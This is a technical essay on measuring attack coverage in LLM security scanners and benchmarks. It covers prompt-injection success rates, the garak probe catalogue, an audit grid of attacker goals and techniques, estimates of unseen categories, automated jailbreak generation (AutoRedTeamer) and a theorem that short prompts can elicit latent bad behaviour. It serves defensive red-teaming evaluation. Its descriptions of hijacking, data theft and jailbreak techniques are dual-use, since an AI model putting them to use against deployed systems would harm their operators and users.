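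One disagreement remains either way. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the worst model on InjecAgent, with an attack success rate of 42% against 2% for the next worst, but it ranked in the middle on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks cover the same risk category, and both give agents a limited set of tools, use fixed rules for scoring and check whether the agent took a particular action. Still, this is one model, and its InjecAgent score comes from only 50 cases.

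*On Task, Off Track* gives firmer evidence that tests in the same category can give different results. It compares AgentDojo's fixed attack goals with goals closer to the user's own task, such as making the agent return an incorrect result. With the closer goals, the success rate of single-attempt attacks rose from 0.8% to 13.7% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.7% to 3.4% on Claude Opus 5. The two models seemed equally resistant to prompt injection when tested with the fixed goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about four times as high with the closer ones.

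The order of models changed too. On a separate set of language tasks, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate when the attacker wanted a harmful result, at 4.1%. When the attacker wanted an incorrect result, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.6%, and Claude Opus 5's rate was 19.2%. A crosswalk with a single row for prompt injection would treat these as the same test. Prompt injection is only the technique, so the row also needs to include the attacker's intent, here a harmful or an incorrect result.

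Before switching scanners, a team should run both on the same version of its target, even if their categories seem to match. If the old scanner reports a 5% failure rate for prompt injection and the new one reports 15%, the difference comes from the tests, the detectors or chance, because the target has not changed. Otherwise, the team could easily mistake the effect of changing scanners for a decline in safety.

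## Calculating how much of the attack range is covered

Once a crosswalk shows which categories a scanner tests, people often reduce it to one figure:

coverage = categories tested ÷ categories on the list

Measured coverage depends on which list of attacks is chosen. CyberSecEval and Giskard each have tests in two of the five attack groups that Brokman and colleagues used, so both cover 40% of the groups. But those groups contain about 35 attack types, of which Giskard covers eight (23%) and CyberSecEval four (11%).

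Reviews of whole fields have the same problem. In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported that most of the ten AI-agent risks on their list have at least one benchmark that mainly tests them. In the same month, Iyer and colleagues reported that the benchmarks they checked miss three quarters of their grid of attacks. Both can be right, because the first review measured coverage of risks and the second measured coverage of attacks. The tests for a covered risk can also be rather uniform. Of the 40 main benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 run in a sandbox and 26 give the agent only a limited set of tools.

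*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matches benchmark questions to the risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and measures coverage of a risk as the percentage of all questions that match it. It reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 0.4% for loss of control. The 1.7% represents 3,396 questions, which could be plenty for a test. Adding another 100,000 questions about manipulation would lower that figure to about 1.1%, even though all 3,396 questions would remain. This kind of percentage shows where test writers have put their effort, but it is little evidence of whether a risk has enough tests.

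### The Palo Alto Networks audit

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks sorted 2,521 attacks from 932 papers into a tree with 507 leaves, or narrowest categories. Attacks from the papers fall into 401 of the leaves. The researchers added the other 106 from the security literature or by reasoning about possible threats.

They then placed every leaf in a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques. The goals come from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat to software. They dropped two of the six as irrelevant to attacks on a running model. An attack goes under harmful output if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and under hijacking if the model has to take an action, such as calling a tool, for it to succeed.

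They define each technique by the defence it gets past:

| Technique | Defence that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always gives its instructions the right priority |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that sees through every disguise of a text |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work as well for images and sound as for text |
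| Indirect injection | A model that always distinguishes its instructions from outside data |
| Model internals | Protections built into the model's architecture |

Sorting attacks this way makes a blank column useful to a developer, because it shows a defence that the benchmarks don't test. But the sorting is also harder, because people have to decide both what an attack looks like and why it works.

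The two experts agreed on the cell for 86.1% of attacks but on the leaf for only 70.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for leaves. Kappa for leaves is about the same as the raw agreement because two people choosing among 507 leaves would almost never agree by chance. For cells, the two figures imply that the experts would agree by chance about 13% of the time. They disagreed on the cell for six of the 15 attacks that disclose information and four of the 15 that disrupt a service. Few of the benchmarks test these goals, so the emptiest parts of the grid also have some of the least certain boundaries.

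In a separate step, Iyer and colleagues measured coverage by reading each benchmark's documentation and matching its test methods to cells. They counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark had one to four methods.

### One audit, several percentages

The main audit covers HarmBench and two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The table shows the number of leaves in each cell. Bold marks full coverage and an asterisk marks partial coverage.

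| Attacker's goal | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78* | **108** | **125** | 53* | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 | 68 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 | 35 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

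HarmBench covers the four marked cells in the top row, and the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both cover the other two. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but only HarmBench shares no cells with the others.

Every way of calculating coverage from this table fits one formula:

coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here c is 1 for a covered cell and 0 for an uncovered one, and w is the weight that someone gives the cell. Partial coverage can count as 1, as 0 or as something in between. The same three benchmarks then produce these results:

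| Weight | Partial coverage counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell equal | 1 | 6/24 = 25% |
| Every cell equal | ½ | 5/24 = 21% |
| Every cell equal | 0 | 4/24 = 17% |
| Only cells with a leaf, all equal | 1 | 5/19 = 26% |
| Only cells with a leaf, all equal | 0 | 3/19 = 16% |
| Number of leaves | 1 | 409/507 = 81% |
| Number of leaves | 0 | 278/507 = 55% |

Iyer and colleagues lead with 25% and also mention a leaf-weighted figure of about 80%. The 80% is the share of leaves that sit in a cell with at least one test, not the share of known attacks that the benchmarks test. Even if each of HarmBench's 18 attack methods matched a different leaf, HarmBench would directly test less than 4% of the 507 leaves. All 78 leaves in the instructional cell count as covered because of three methods, one of which is the plain request with no technique applied.

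The 5/19 figure leaves out five cells that have no leaves, although one of them, stealing information by indirect injection, counts as covered. Iyer and colleagues call this empty cell a gap in the literature they collected, but 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases try to steal data this way. The relevant leaves may be under hijacking instead. If the researchers had added a leaf here themselves, as they did for 106 other attacks, the result would have been 6/20, or 30%.

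### How far the result depends on the grid

Iyer and colleagues argue that their finding is "invariant to reasonable changes in matrix resolution" because none of the benchmarks tests service disruption or model internals. Regrouping the techniques therefore cannot fill the service disruption row, and a column for model internals would also stay empty. They accept that merging columns would raise the coverage percentage, but write that splitting rows or columns can only lower it.

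The percentage is easy to recalculate for other grids:

| Change to the grid | Cells covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Merge persuasion and obfuscation | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Merge cross-modal and indirect injection | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Merge stealing information and disrupting the service | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Split harmful output into two goals, both tested as before | 10 of 30 | 33% |
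| Leave out service disruption | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Leave out service disruption and model internals | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Keep the two unused STRIDE threats as empty rows | 6 of 36 | 17% |

The fifth line contradicts the claim about splitting. Suppose someone divides harmful output into content that helps with crimes and content that abuses people, and HarmBench tests both with all four techniques. The grid gains six cells, four of them covered, so coverage goes up. Splitting lowers the figure only when the new cells have less coverage than the grid as a whole. A benchmark's makers could therefore raise their score by using finer categories for the things they already test.

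Merging rows can also hide a gap. When stealing information and disrupting the service become one goal, tests for stealing information give the merged row a covered cell, and a reader can no longer tell that service disruption has no tests.

So the blank row and column are a firmer finding than the 25%, and more useful to someone planning new tests. But they still depend on which benchmarks the researchers checked. Iyer and colleagues also mapped AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, none of which filled a new cell. However, their evidence on service disruption includes BenchOverflow, a 2026 project that measures how plain prompts make models produce far too much text. If it counted as a benchmark, the row would no longer be blank and coverage would be 7/24, or 29%.

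They acknowledge that private test suites may cover more cells, and conclude that their audit gives a lower bound on the gap. It should be an upper bound, since adding the suites they left out could not widen the gap. The six benchmarks they audited also don't include any scanners. One probe in the divergence module of NVIDIA's garak list tries to make the target leak data without using any outside document, and it probably belongs in a cell that all six leave blank.

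Leaving out part of the grid is reasonable when it doesn't apply to the target. For a text-only chatbot with no tools and no outside documents, three goals and three techniques might remain, and the benchmarks would cover three of the nine cells. Dropping the model internals column altogether is harder to justify. Iyer and colleagues say that tests for this column need access to the inside of the model, but the column has 33 leaves, and they count only six of the 507 leaves as needing such access or physical hardware.

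### Choosing the weights

Iyer and colleagues prefer to weight every cell equally. A leaf exists mostly because somebody published an attack, so weighting by leaves gives benchmarks more credit for testing what researchers already study. Service disruption has only 27 leaves, but an attack of this kind can do serious damage. In one study they cite, five requests a minute were enough to cut a service's throughput to 1% of its capacity. Another hundred tests of harmful output would not help an operator who is worried about such an attack.

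Leaf counts also change with what researchers choose to study. Harmful output fell from 92% of the attack groups in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. If the weights followed these counts, HarmBench's coverage would have fallen even if the benchmark stayed the same.

This is a good argument against leaf weighting, but a weaker one for equal weighting. Equal weighting treats disruption by obfuscation, which has one leaf, as just as important as harmful output by obfuscation, which has 125. That equality results from how the researchers divided the categories, not from a study of the two risks.

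Another option is to weight each cell by the harm it is likely to cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) takes a method from safety engineering that breaks risk down into the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. A cell's weight could be the product of the two:

weight = probability of the failure × severity of the consequences

This invented example uses the coverage from the audit and two applications. One is a writing aid with no tools, and the other is an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds.

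| Attacker's goal | Cells covered | Share of expected harm, writing aid | Share of expected harm, refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 4 of 6 | 80% | 10% |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 1 of 6 | 0% | 60% |
| Stealing information | 1 of 6 | 10% | 20% |
| Disrupting the service | 0 of 6 | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted coverage** | | **55%** | **20%** |

The same benchmarks look adequate for the writing aid and poor for the refund agent, which seems right. But the calculation spreads the harm from each goal evenly over the six techniques. If the team believes that all hijacking of the refund agent would come through the emails it reads, the one covered cell in that row gets the full 60%, and this guess about attackers raises coverage from 20% to 70% without any change to the benchmarks.

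A team could replace some of the guessing with records of real attacks, weighting each cell by how often its users, or users of similar products, try that kind of attack. Some evidence suggests that research is a poor substitute for these records. A 2024 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, cited by Iyer and colleagues, found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. That would be a reason to give model internals a low weight.

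Weights based on use have faults too. Logs contain only the attempts that somebody noticed, and a new product has no logs. Frequency also ignores severity, so a thousand attempts to make a chatbot swear would outweigh one attempt to steal the customer database. Attackers may also move to whatever the team has neglected, so last year's record is a bad guide to the cells with low weights.

garak already has a rough system of this kind. garak's developers sort probes into tiers by whether a failure points to a security risk, how common the vulnerable set-up is, and whether the probe tests resistance to attack. They don't regard content safety as part of security. The overall grade then gives tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2 and leaves out the lower tiers. For someone securing a company's internal tools, this makes sense. For a children's homework helper it does not, because seven of the eight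 RealToxicityPrompts probes are in tier 3 and so have no effect on the grade.

Equal weights on an agreed grid are probably best for comparing two scanners, since neither side can adjust them. Weights based on harm are more useful when a team is deciding which blank cell to fill next, provided the team writes the weights down and tries a few alternatives.

### Tests in the catalogue and tests in the run

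A scan may not test every category in the scanner's catalogue. NVIDIA's March 2026 list of garak probes has 178 entries and marks 86 (48%) as defaults. These defaults are for the standard configuration of Auditor, an NVIDIA service that runs garak. Of the 35 modules, 23 (66%) have at least one default probe.

Of the 92 garak probes that don't run by default, 24 are longer versions of ones that do, so omitting them reduces depth but removes no categories. Other omissions leave a category untested. For example, the default scan includes none of the five Do-Not-Answer probes and none of the three probes that use images or sound. On Iyer and colleagues' grid, the full catalogue would cover harmful output by cross-modal attack, but the default scan would not.

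The Do-Not-Answer probes are in tier 9, which holds duplicated, outdated and unstable probes as well as those that involve no attack. garak's developers describe this tier as "OK to ignore for now", unless there is a content-safety issue that other assessments don't cover. A team could still add the Do-Not-Answer probes by name and use their plain requests as a baseline for jailbreak results, but the overall grade would exclude these probes.

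Setting garak to "all" does not guarantee that every probe runs. NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* describes this setting as every probe in the garak library, but according to garak's own documentation, "all" is the default setting and default scans leave out probes that the developers have marked inactive. A team should therefore check the probe names in the log before saying it ran everything.

The amount of testing can also change while the categories stay much the same. In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* put the default run at about 29,000 requests to the target. By spring 2026, NVIDIA put it at about 79,070, or 2.7 times as many. Both versions used three answers per prompt, and the only change to the list of modules was that one had replaced another, so coverage by module was unchanged. When garak runs on its own, it displays a caution by default that the results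 may not be very thorough.

Coverage can shrink again after the run starts. Suppose a team plans to test 20 categories. The scanner's catalogue has probes for 16, the chosen configuration runs probes for 11, and the detector can't score any of the answers in one of those 11. The team could report coverage of 80%, 55% or 50%, but it has scored results for only 50% of the categories it planned to test.

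### What a coverage statement should report

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), a methodology paper for the MLCommons jailbreak test, argues that nobody can justify a coverage claim without a taxonomy that explains why the test includes some attacks and excludes others. Without one, an outside auditor couldn't check whether the test represents the range of attacks. The paper's own taxonomy sorts attacks by how they change a single prompt, and every prompt must fit exactly one of the lowest-level categories. Otherwise, a prompt that combines role-play with a cipher could count towards two categories, and a small test suite could appear to cover a lot.

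They also say what they leave out, including attacks over several turns and indirect injection. Because of these exclusions, a test suite could cover their whole taxonomy and still fill perhaps three or four of the 24 cells in Iyer and colleagues' grid, so its coverage would be 100% by the taxonomy but about 15% by the grid.

A reader can interpret a coverage figure only if the statement includes the following:

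- The scheme, with its date, its scope and any categories that the team removed. If the categories have different weights, the statement should give those too.
- The version of the scanner and the configuration.
- The names of the probes that actually ran, taken from the log. Probes that failed, or whose answers the detector couldn't score, belong in a separate list.
- The number of different prompts in each category, and how many answers the target gave to each. One prompt answered 30 times is not 30 prompts.
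- The rule for partial coverage, including how many prompts a category needs before it counts and what happens to a prompt that fits two categories.

For an invented scan, the statement might read: "We used garak 0.18.0 with the attached configuration and the 24-cell grid of May 2026. The log lists the 94 probes that ran. We assigned each prompt to one cell. Seven cells had at least 30 different prompts, each answered five times, and we count these as covered. Three cells had 1 to 29 prompts, and 14 had none. Coverage is 7/24 (29%), or 10/24 (42%) if the three partly tested cells count. The untested cells include all six for service disruption."

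A reader whose product can't process images could drop the cross-modal column and recalculate coverage from the list of cells. Someone running a paid service on a tight budget would probably skip to the last sentence.

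## Judging whether a category set is complete

A scan can have tests in every category on its list and still miss an attack because the list has no category for it. Such gaps are hard to detect because attackers keep inventing techniques and nobody has a full list to compare with. The list of harms is also open-ended because it depends on the target. For example, an assistant that gains the ability to issue refunds can fail in new ways.

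Garak's developers describe their typology of behaviours as "not exhaustive and not intended to be exhaustive". The typology has no code for a harm that nobody has discussed yet.

Adding a category called "other" makes a list look complete because every prompt then has a place, but the tester learns nothing about what is missing. garak's policies can hide gaps in a similar but less obvious way. If a user's policy allows or forbids toxicity as a whole, garak applies that decision to every specific behaviour under toxicity that the user hasn't set separately, including behaviours the user never considered.

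### Four checks on one taxonomy

A tester can still look for signs that a list is incomplete. The Palo Alto Networks audit, which sorted attacks from research papers into 507 categories, includes four checks for such signs.

One way to check whether a category set is complete is to derive categories from a threat model, a description of what attackers want and which parts of the system they can reach. In this way, Iyer and colleagues added 106 categories that were not in any paper they had collected, such as instructions hidden in audio or in calendar invitations. These made up about a fifth of their list.

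They also checked whether each of the five empty cells in their grid of goals and techniques described a possible attack. They judged that three did, and that the other two would require an attacker to get past two defences at once. One of the three was for disrupting a service through images or sound. Their papers contained such an attack, a doctored video that made a model write over 200 times as much text, but they had filed it in a neighbouring cell. An empty cell can therefore reflect a gap in research, an unlikely attack or a decision about where to file an attack.

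A threat model can reveal categories that researchers have neglected, but it includes only what its makers think of. Iyer and colleagues left out two STRIDE threats. One of them, spoofing (pretending to be someone else), arguably belongs on the list for an agent that takes orders by email.

Another check is to watch for saturation. If new reports keep describing attacks that are already on the list, the list may be nearly complete. The audit's figures by half-year, leaving out early 2023 because it had only three papers, are:

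| Period | Papers | Mentions of attacks | New attacks | New attacks as a share of mentions | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

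Iyer and colleagues write that the share of new attacks settled at about 18%. That is close to the average for the whole period, but the share fell to 14.7% in late 2024 and has risen in every half-year since. They also warn that the 18% is only an apparent rate. The language model that extracted attacks from the papers missed 9 of 85 in a manual check, all of them lesser-known, so it may also miss some new ones. But a paper usually describes its own new attack prominently, which makes that attack easier to extract.

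The share of new attacks also depends on how many old attacks the papers discuss. If a paper introduces one attack and compares it with four older ones, 20% of its attacks are new, but with nine older ones the share falls to 10%. The last column of the table avoids this problem, and its values have barely changed since early 2024. There is little sign that researchers are running out of new attacks.

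But a new attack doesn't necessarily need a new category. Iyer and colleagues interpret their rate as the share of reported attacks that extend the taxonomy, which seems too strong, since 2,360 distinct attacks fit into 401 of their categories. The number of reported attacks that fit no category is more relevant to completeness. There were 161 (6.4%). The researchers dropped all of them after review, mostly because they were not attacks or were out of scope, and considered about eight borderline.

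The share of new attacks also varies a lot by branch. It is 11.0% for methods of generating attacks, but 39.6% for information disclosure and 41.5% for attacks that interfere with how a model generates text. A team could reasonably stop adding categories for methods of generating attacks and keep searching the other two branches.

A low number of misfits is weak evidence that a set is complete if its categories are broad enough to hold almost anything, so the third check is to look inside the catch-all categories. Of the audit's 60 categories with ten or more distinct attacks, the largest covers altered images, and the researchers recommend splitting it into four. A large category isn't always a catch-all, though. Another holds 67 attacks related to GCG, the machine-optimised attack with 29 names, and many of these may be close variants.

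The age of the attacks can also suggest that a category set is incomplete. In the category for prompts that a language model refines over several attempts, 40 of the 57 attacks were new, so the list may lag behind research in that area. Splitting the six catch-all categories that gained the most new attacks would not change the number of covered cells in the grid, so a team that tracked only coverage would miss the problem. To find it, the team would have to read a sample from each large category and check whether the items need different detectors or defences.

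Finally, a tester can compare the list with an independent source. Iyer and colleagues checked another survey's references and found 26 papers on attacks within their scope. Their own collection contained only eight of these, but their taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection had cited them.

That is a good result for the taxonomy, but 18 papers is a small sample. Even if the taxonomy lacked 15% of techniques, 18 randomly chosen papers would all pass this check about 5% of the time. Both sources also consist mainly of academic papers, so they probably share some gaps, such as an attack discussed only on a Portuguese-language forum. A company's support tickets would be a more independent source, as would a day of testing by people who haven't seen the list.

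### Estimating how much remains unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed a solution at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). Applied to test findings, it is

chance that the next finding belongs to a new category ≈ f₁ ÷ n

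where n is the number of findings and f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once. To see why this works, set aside one finding and ask whether its category appears among the others. It will be missing only if that finding was the category's sole example. The share of findings for which this is true is f₁/n, which is a reasonable guess for the next finding too.

Suppose a red team has 500 findings in 60 categories. Twenty of the categories have one finding each, and eight have two. The chance that the next finding belongs to a new category is about 20/500, or 4%. The 95% interval, using a standard approximation, is roughly 2% to 6%.

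This does not mean that the team has found 96% of the categories. The unseen ones are probably rare, so many of them could share that 4%. Another formula from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, uses the number of categories seen twice, f₂, to estimate the total:

estimated total = categories seen + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

The Chao1 estimate here is 60 + (499/500) × 400/16, or about 85 categories, so the team has found about 71% of them. The estimated 4% chance that the next case falls in a new category is the figure needed to plan next month's workload, but the 25 categories that may be missing matter more to someone worried about a rare but disastrous failure.

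*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs to find bugs in other software. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image library, and each path through the library's code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. By 24 hours, that chance was less than one in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, the same estimate serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one.

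Researchers have also applied these methods to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related estimator for knowledge a model has but hasn't yet expressed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) counts the different meanings among a model's answers. Under a simple assumption about how common each meaning is, if there are more than four meanings, ten answers are expected to miss at least one. garak's default of five answers per prompt could therefore easily miss a kind of answer the target sometimes gives.

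The estimate is easy to misuse with a scanner. Böhme stresses that it applies only to inputs the tool can generate and failures its detector can recognise. A scanner with a fixed list of prompts can't discover a new technique however long it runs. If the team counts five hits on the same prompt as five findings, categories seen once nearly disappear and the estimate drops towards zero. Moving the 20 single findings into "other" has the same effect, and makes the list look complete by hiding evidence of missing categories.

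### Why adaptive attackers break the estimate

The calculation also assumes that each category stays about as likely to turn up as before. Even a fuzzer can break this assumption, because some fuzzers save inputs that found something new and generate variations on them. Ten minutes into Böhme's example, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most later forecasts were within a percentage point, and Böhme expects the problem to shrink as discoveries slow down.

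There is less reason to expect that with human attackers. When a company blocks one technique, attackers look for another, and a method that works can spread quickly. The target also changes. Suppose the red team's company fixes the most common weaknesses after those 500 findings and gives its assistant access to email. The estimate of about four findings in new categories among the next 100 would still be correct for the old assistant and the people who were attacking it, but there might now be 30.

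For this reason, the estimate is most useful for deciding when to end a particular exercise. If the same testers are working on the same target and the chance of a new category has fallen from 10% to 1%, another week will probably add little. A different group of testers might still find a new category on the first day.

### Searching for gaps without a hand-made list

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for concepts that a benchmark doesn't test by examining a model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into thousands of features. Each feature has a short label for the concept it seems to represent, such as cooking times in recipes. If a benchmark's prompts barely activate a feature, they count its concept as missing from the benchmark.

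An analysis using features from Llama 3.1 8B found 314 concepts missing from a set of ten benchmarks. (The match with the 314 categories in AIR is a coincidence.) The missing concepts include an assistant explaining its limitations and questions of regulatory compliance. Keeping professional boundaries during role-play was among the least tested concepts. A team building a customer-service assistant could get useful ideas from this list. But the ten benchmarks test subjects such as facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias, so the result doesn't show that security scanners have the same gaps.

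Users of the method must still decide what a test is for. Nearly every benchmark lacked at least 30% of the concepts, often for good reason. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need questions about football. The researchers used a language model to pick out the missing concepts that seemed relevant to each benchmark.

They also compare their method with garak, but here they look for concepts on which a model performs badly, which is a different question from what the tests leave out. They used 11 of garak's 33 probe categories and excluded jailbreaks, which their method does not analyse. The number of categories that each method marked as weak was:

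| Model | garak | Bohacek and colleagues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The researchers emphasise that their method found every weakness that garak found. For Gemma, however, it marked all 11 categories as weak, so it couldn't have missed any. For Llama, it marked nine, and nine picked at random would include garak's three about half the time. The method also marked more than 10,000 further concepts as weak in Gemma, out of about 16,000, including a set of components for the Java programming language. A list like that would need a lot of sorting before anyone could turn it into a test plan.

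The search for missing concepts seems more promising for scanners. A team could run it on a scanner's own prompts and read the relevant results for ideas. The search needs a model with a suitable autoencoder. This model need not be the target, because the features of two different models gave similar broad themes. The search will miss any concepts that the model doesn't represent.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead finds new techniques by searching a database of academic papers for recent work on jailbreaks. The system scores each paper on its novelty, its difference from existing attacks and its reported results. A language model then writes code for the promising attacks and some combinations of their ideas. The system tests each new attack on a sample of HarmBench requests and revises it if the success rate is below 30%. Attacks that pass join the library, which grew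 from four attacks to twelve in the study. On Llama 3.1 70B, the larger library raised the attack success rate from 75% to 82%.

This could keep a scanner's list of techniques up to date with much less work. But the system can add only techniques that researchers have published or that a language model can derive from published work, and only if they pass the HarmBench test. An attack that leaks a system prompt or runs up costs would probably fail because it doesn't produce the harmful content that HarmBench tests for. The library could therefore grow for years without covering those categories.

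The intents don't grow in the same way. When the system starts from risk categories, it uses the 314 in the AIR taxonomy, a fixed list that people made by hand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the language models inside their system may limit what it finds, and that users could gain a false sense of security if they generalise too far from its results.

### A theorem about what prompts can elicit

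A mathematical result might seem to make any claim of completeness hopeless. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if a model has some probability of showing a behaviour, then under certain assumptions there is a prompt that brings it out. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a part that behaves badly, P₊ is a part that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. The theorem requires that α is above zero, that P₋ has an average score of γ or lower (with γ below zero) whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain different enough to tell apart. The number β measures that difference per sentence. There is then a prompt that makes the model's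 average score for its next sentence lower than γ + ε, for any small ε above zero, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof works because a prompt changes the weights of the two parts. Each sentence that is much more typical of the bad part multiplies that part's weight, relative to the other's, by about e^β. The required prompt length therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about one to seven sentences. If ln(1/α) is 18, the bad part has a starting weight of about one in 66 million, so its behaviour would almost never appear in a baseline test, but a few sentences of prompting could be enough to produce it.

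If the assumptions hold, a long run of passed tests can't prove that a behaviour is impossible. But it is unclear how closely real models fit those assumptions. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models as stand-ins. Their main experiments covered two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

The guarantee also applies only to the model's next sentence. It could cover a hostile remark, but it doesn't show that a prompt can elicit a long and accurate set of instructions, especially from a model that lacks the knowledge. The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues extend it to models with a protective system prompt and to systems that choose the best of several answers. In both cases, the attacker only needs a longer prompt. They note that a limit on prompt length could in theory offer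 some protection. They don't model a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the answer.

More importantly, the theorem concerns individual prompts and does not imply that there are endless kinds of prompts. The proof constructs its prompts the same way for every behaviour, so a tester might put them all under one technique. Similarly, a hate speech category covers every prompt that elicits hate speech, including those nobody has found yet. The theorem is a reason to distrust a 0% failure rate in a category, but it is not evidence that the list is missing a category.

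### Completeness for one stated use

A team can reasonably claim that its set is complete for one application, under one written policy, on a given date. Suppose a bank's assistant answers typed questions and can otherwise only look up the customer's account or pass the conversation to an employee. The bank's policy has 18 rules for it. The assistant can receive text from the customer, the bank's help pages and payment descriptions, which strangers may have written.

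These lists are short enough to check against the bank's documents. A reviewer can confirm that every rule has a matching intent, that the tests include misuse of both actions, and that they deliver text by all three routes, and can identify exactly what is missing. Nobody could do this for "all harms from language models", because there is no document to check against.

Even for this assistant, the team can't list every attack technique, but it can divide techniques by route and by whether the attack takes one message or several. This gives six groups that cover every attack on the assistant. Unlike with "other", a tester can know from each group what kind of test to write. Someone may still invent a technique that falls within a group but doesn't resemble the existing tests, so the team can claim that its groups are complete but not that it has tested every attack in them.

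The policy itself may have gaps. If none of the 18 rules covers customers in financial distress, the category set can match the policy and still have no test for how the assistant treats them. Someone who didn't write the policy should therefore review it, preferably using a list of past complaints. The claim that the set is complete also no longer holds once the bank changes the policy or lets the assistant make transfers or read images.

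An "other" category is useful as long as someone regularly reads what goes into it. For each item, the team either creates a new category or records why the item doesn't need one. If four of the last six items concern joint accounts, for example, the list probably needs a category for them.
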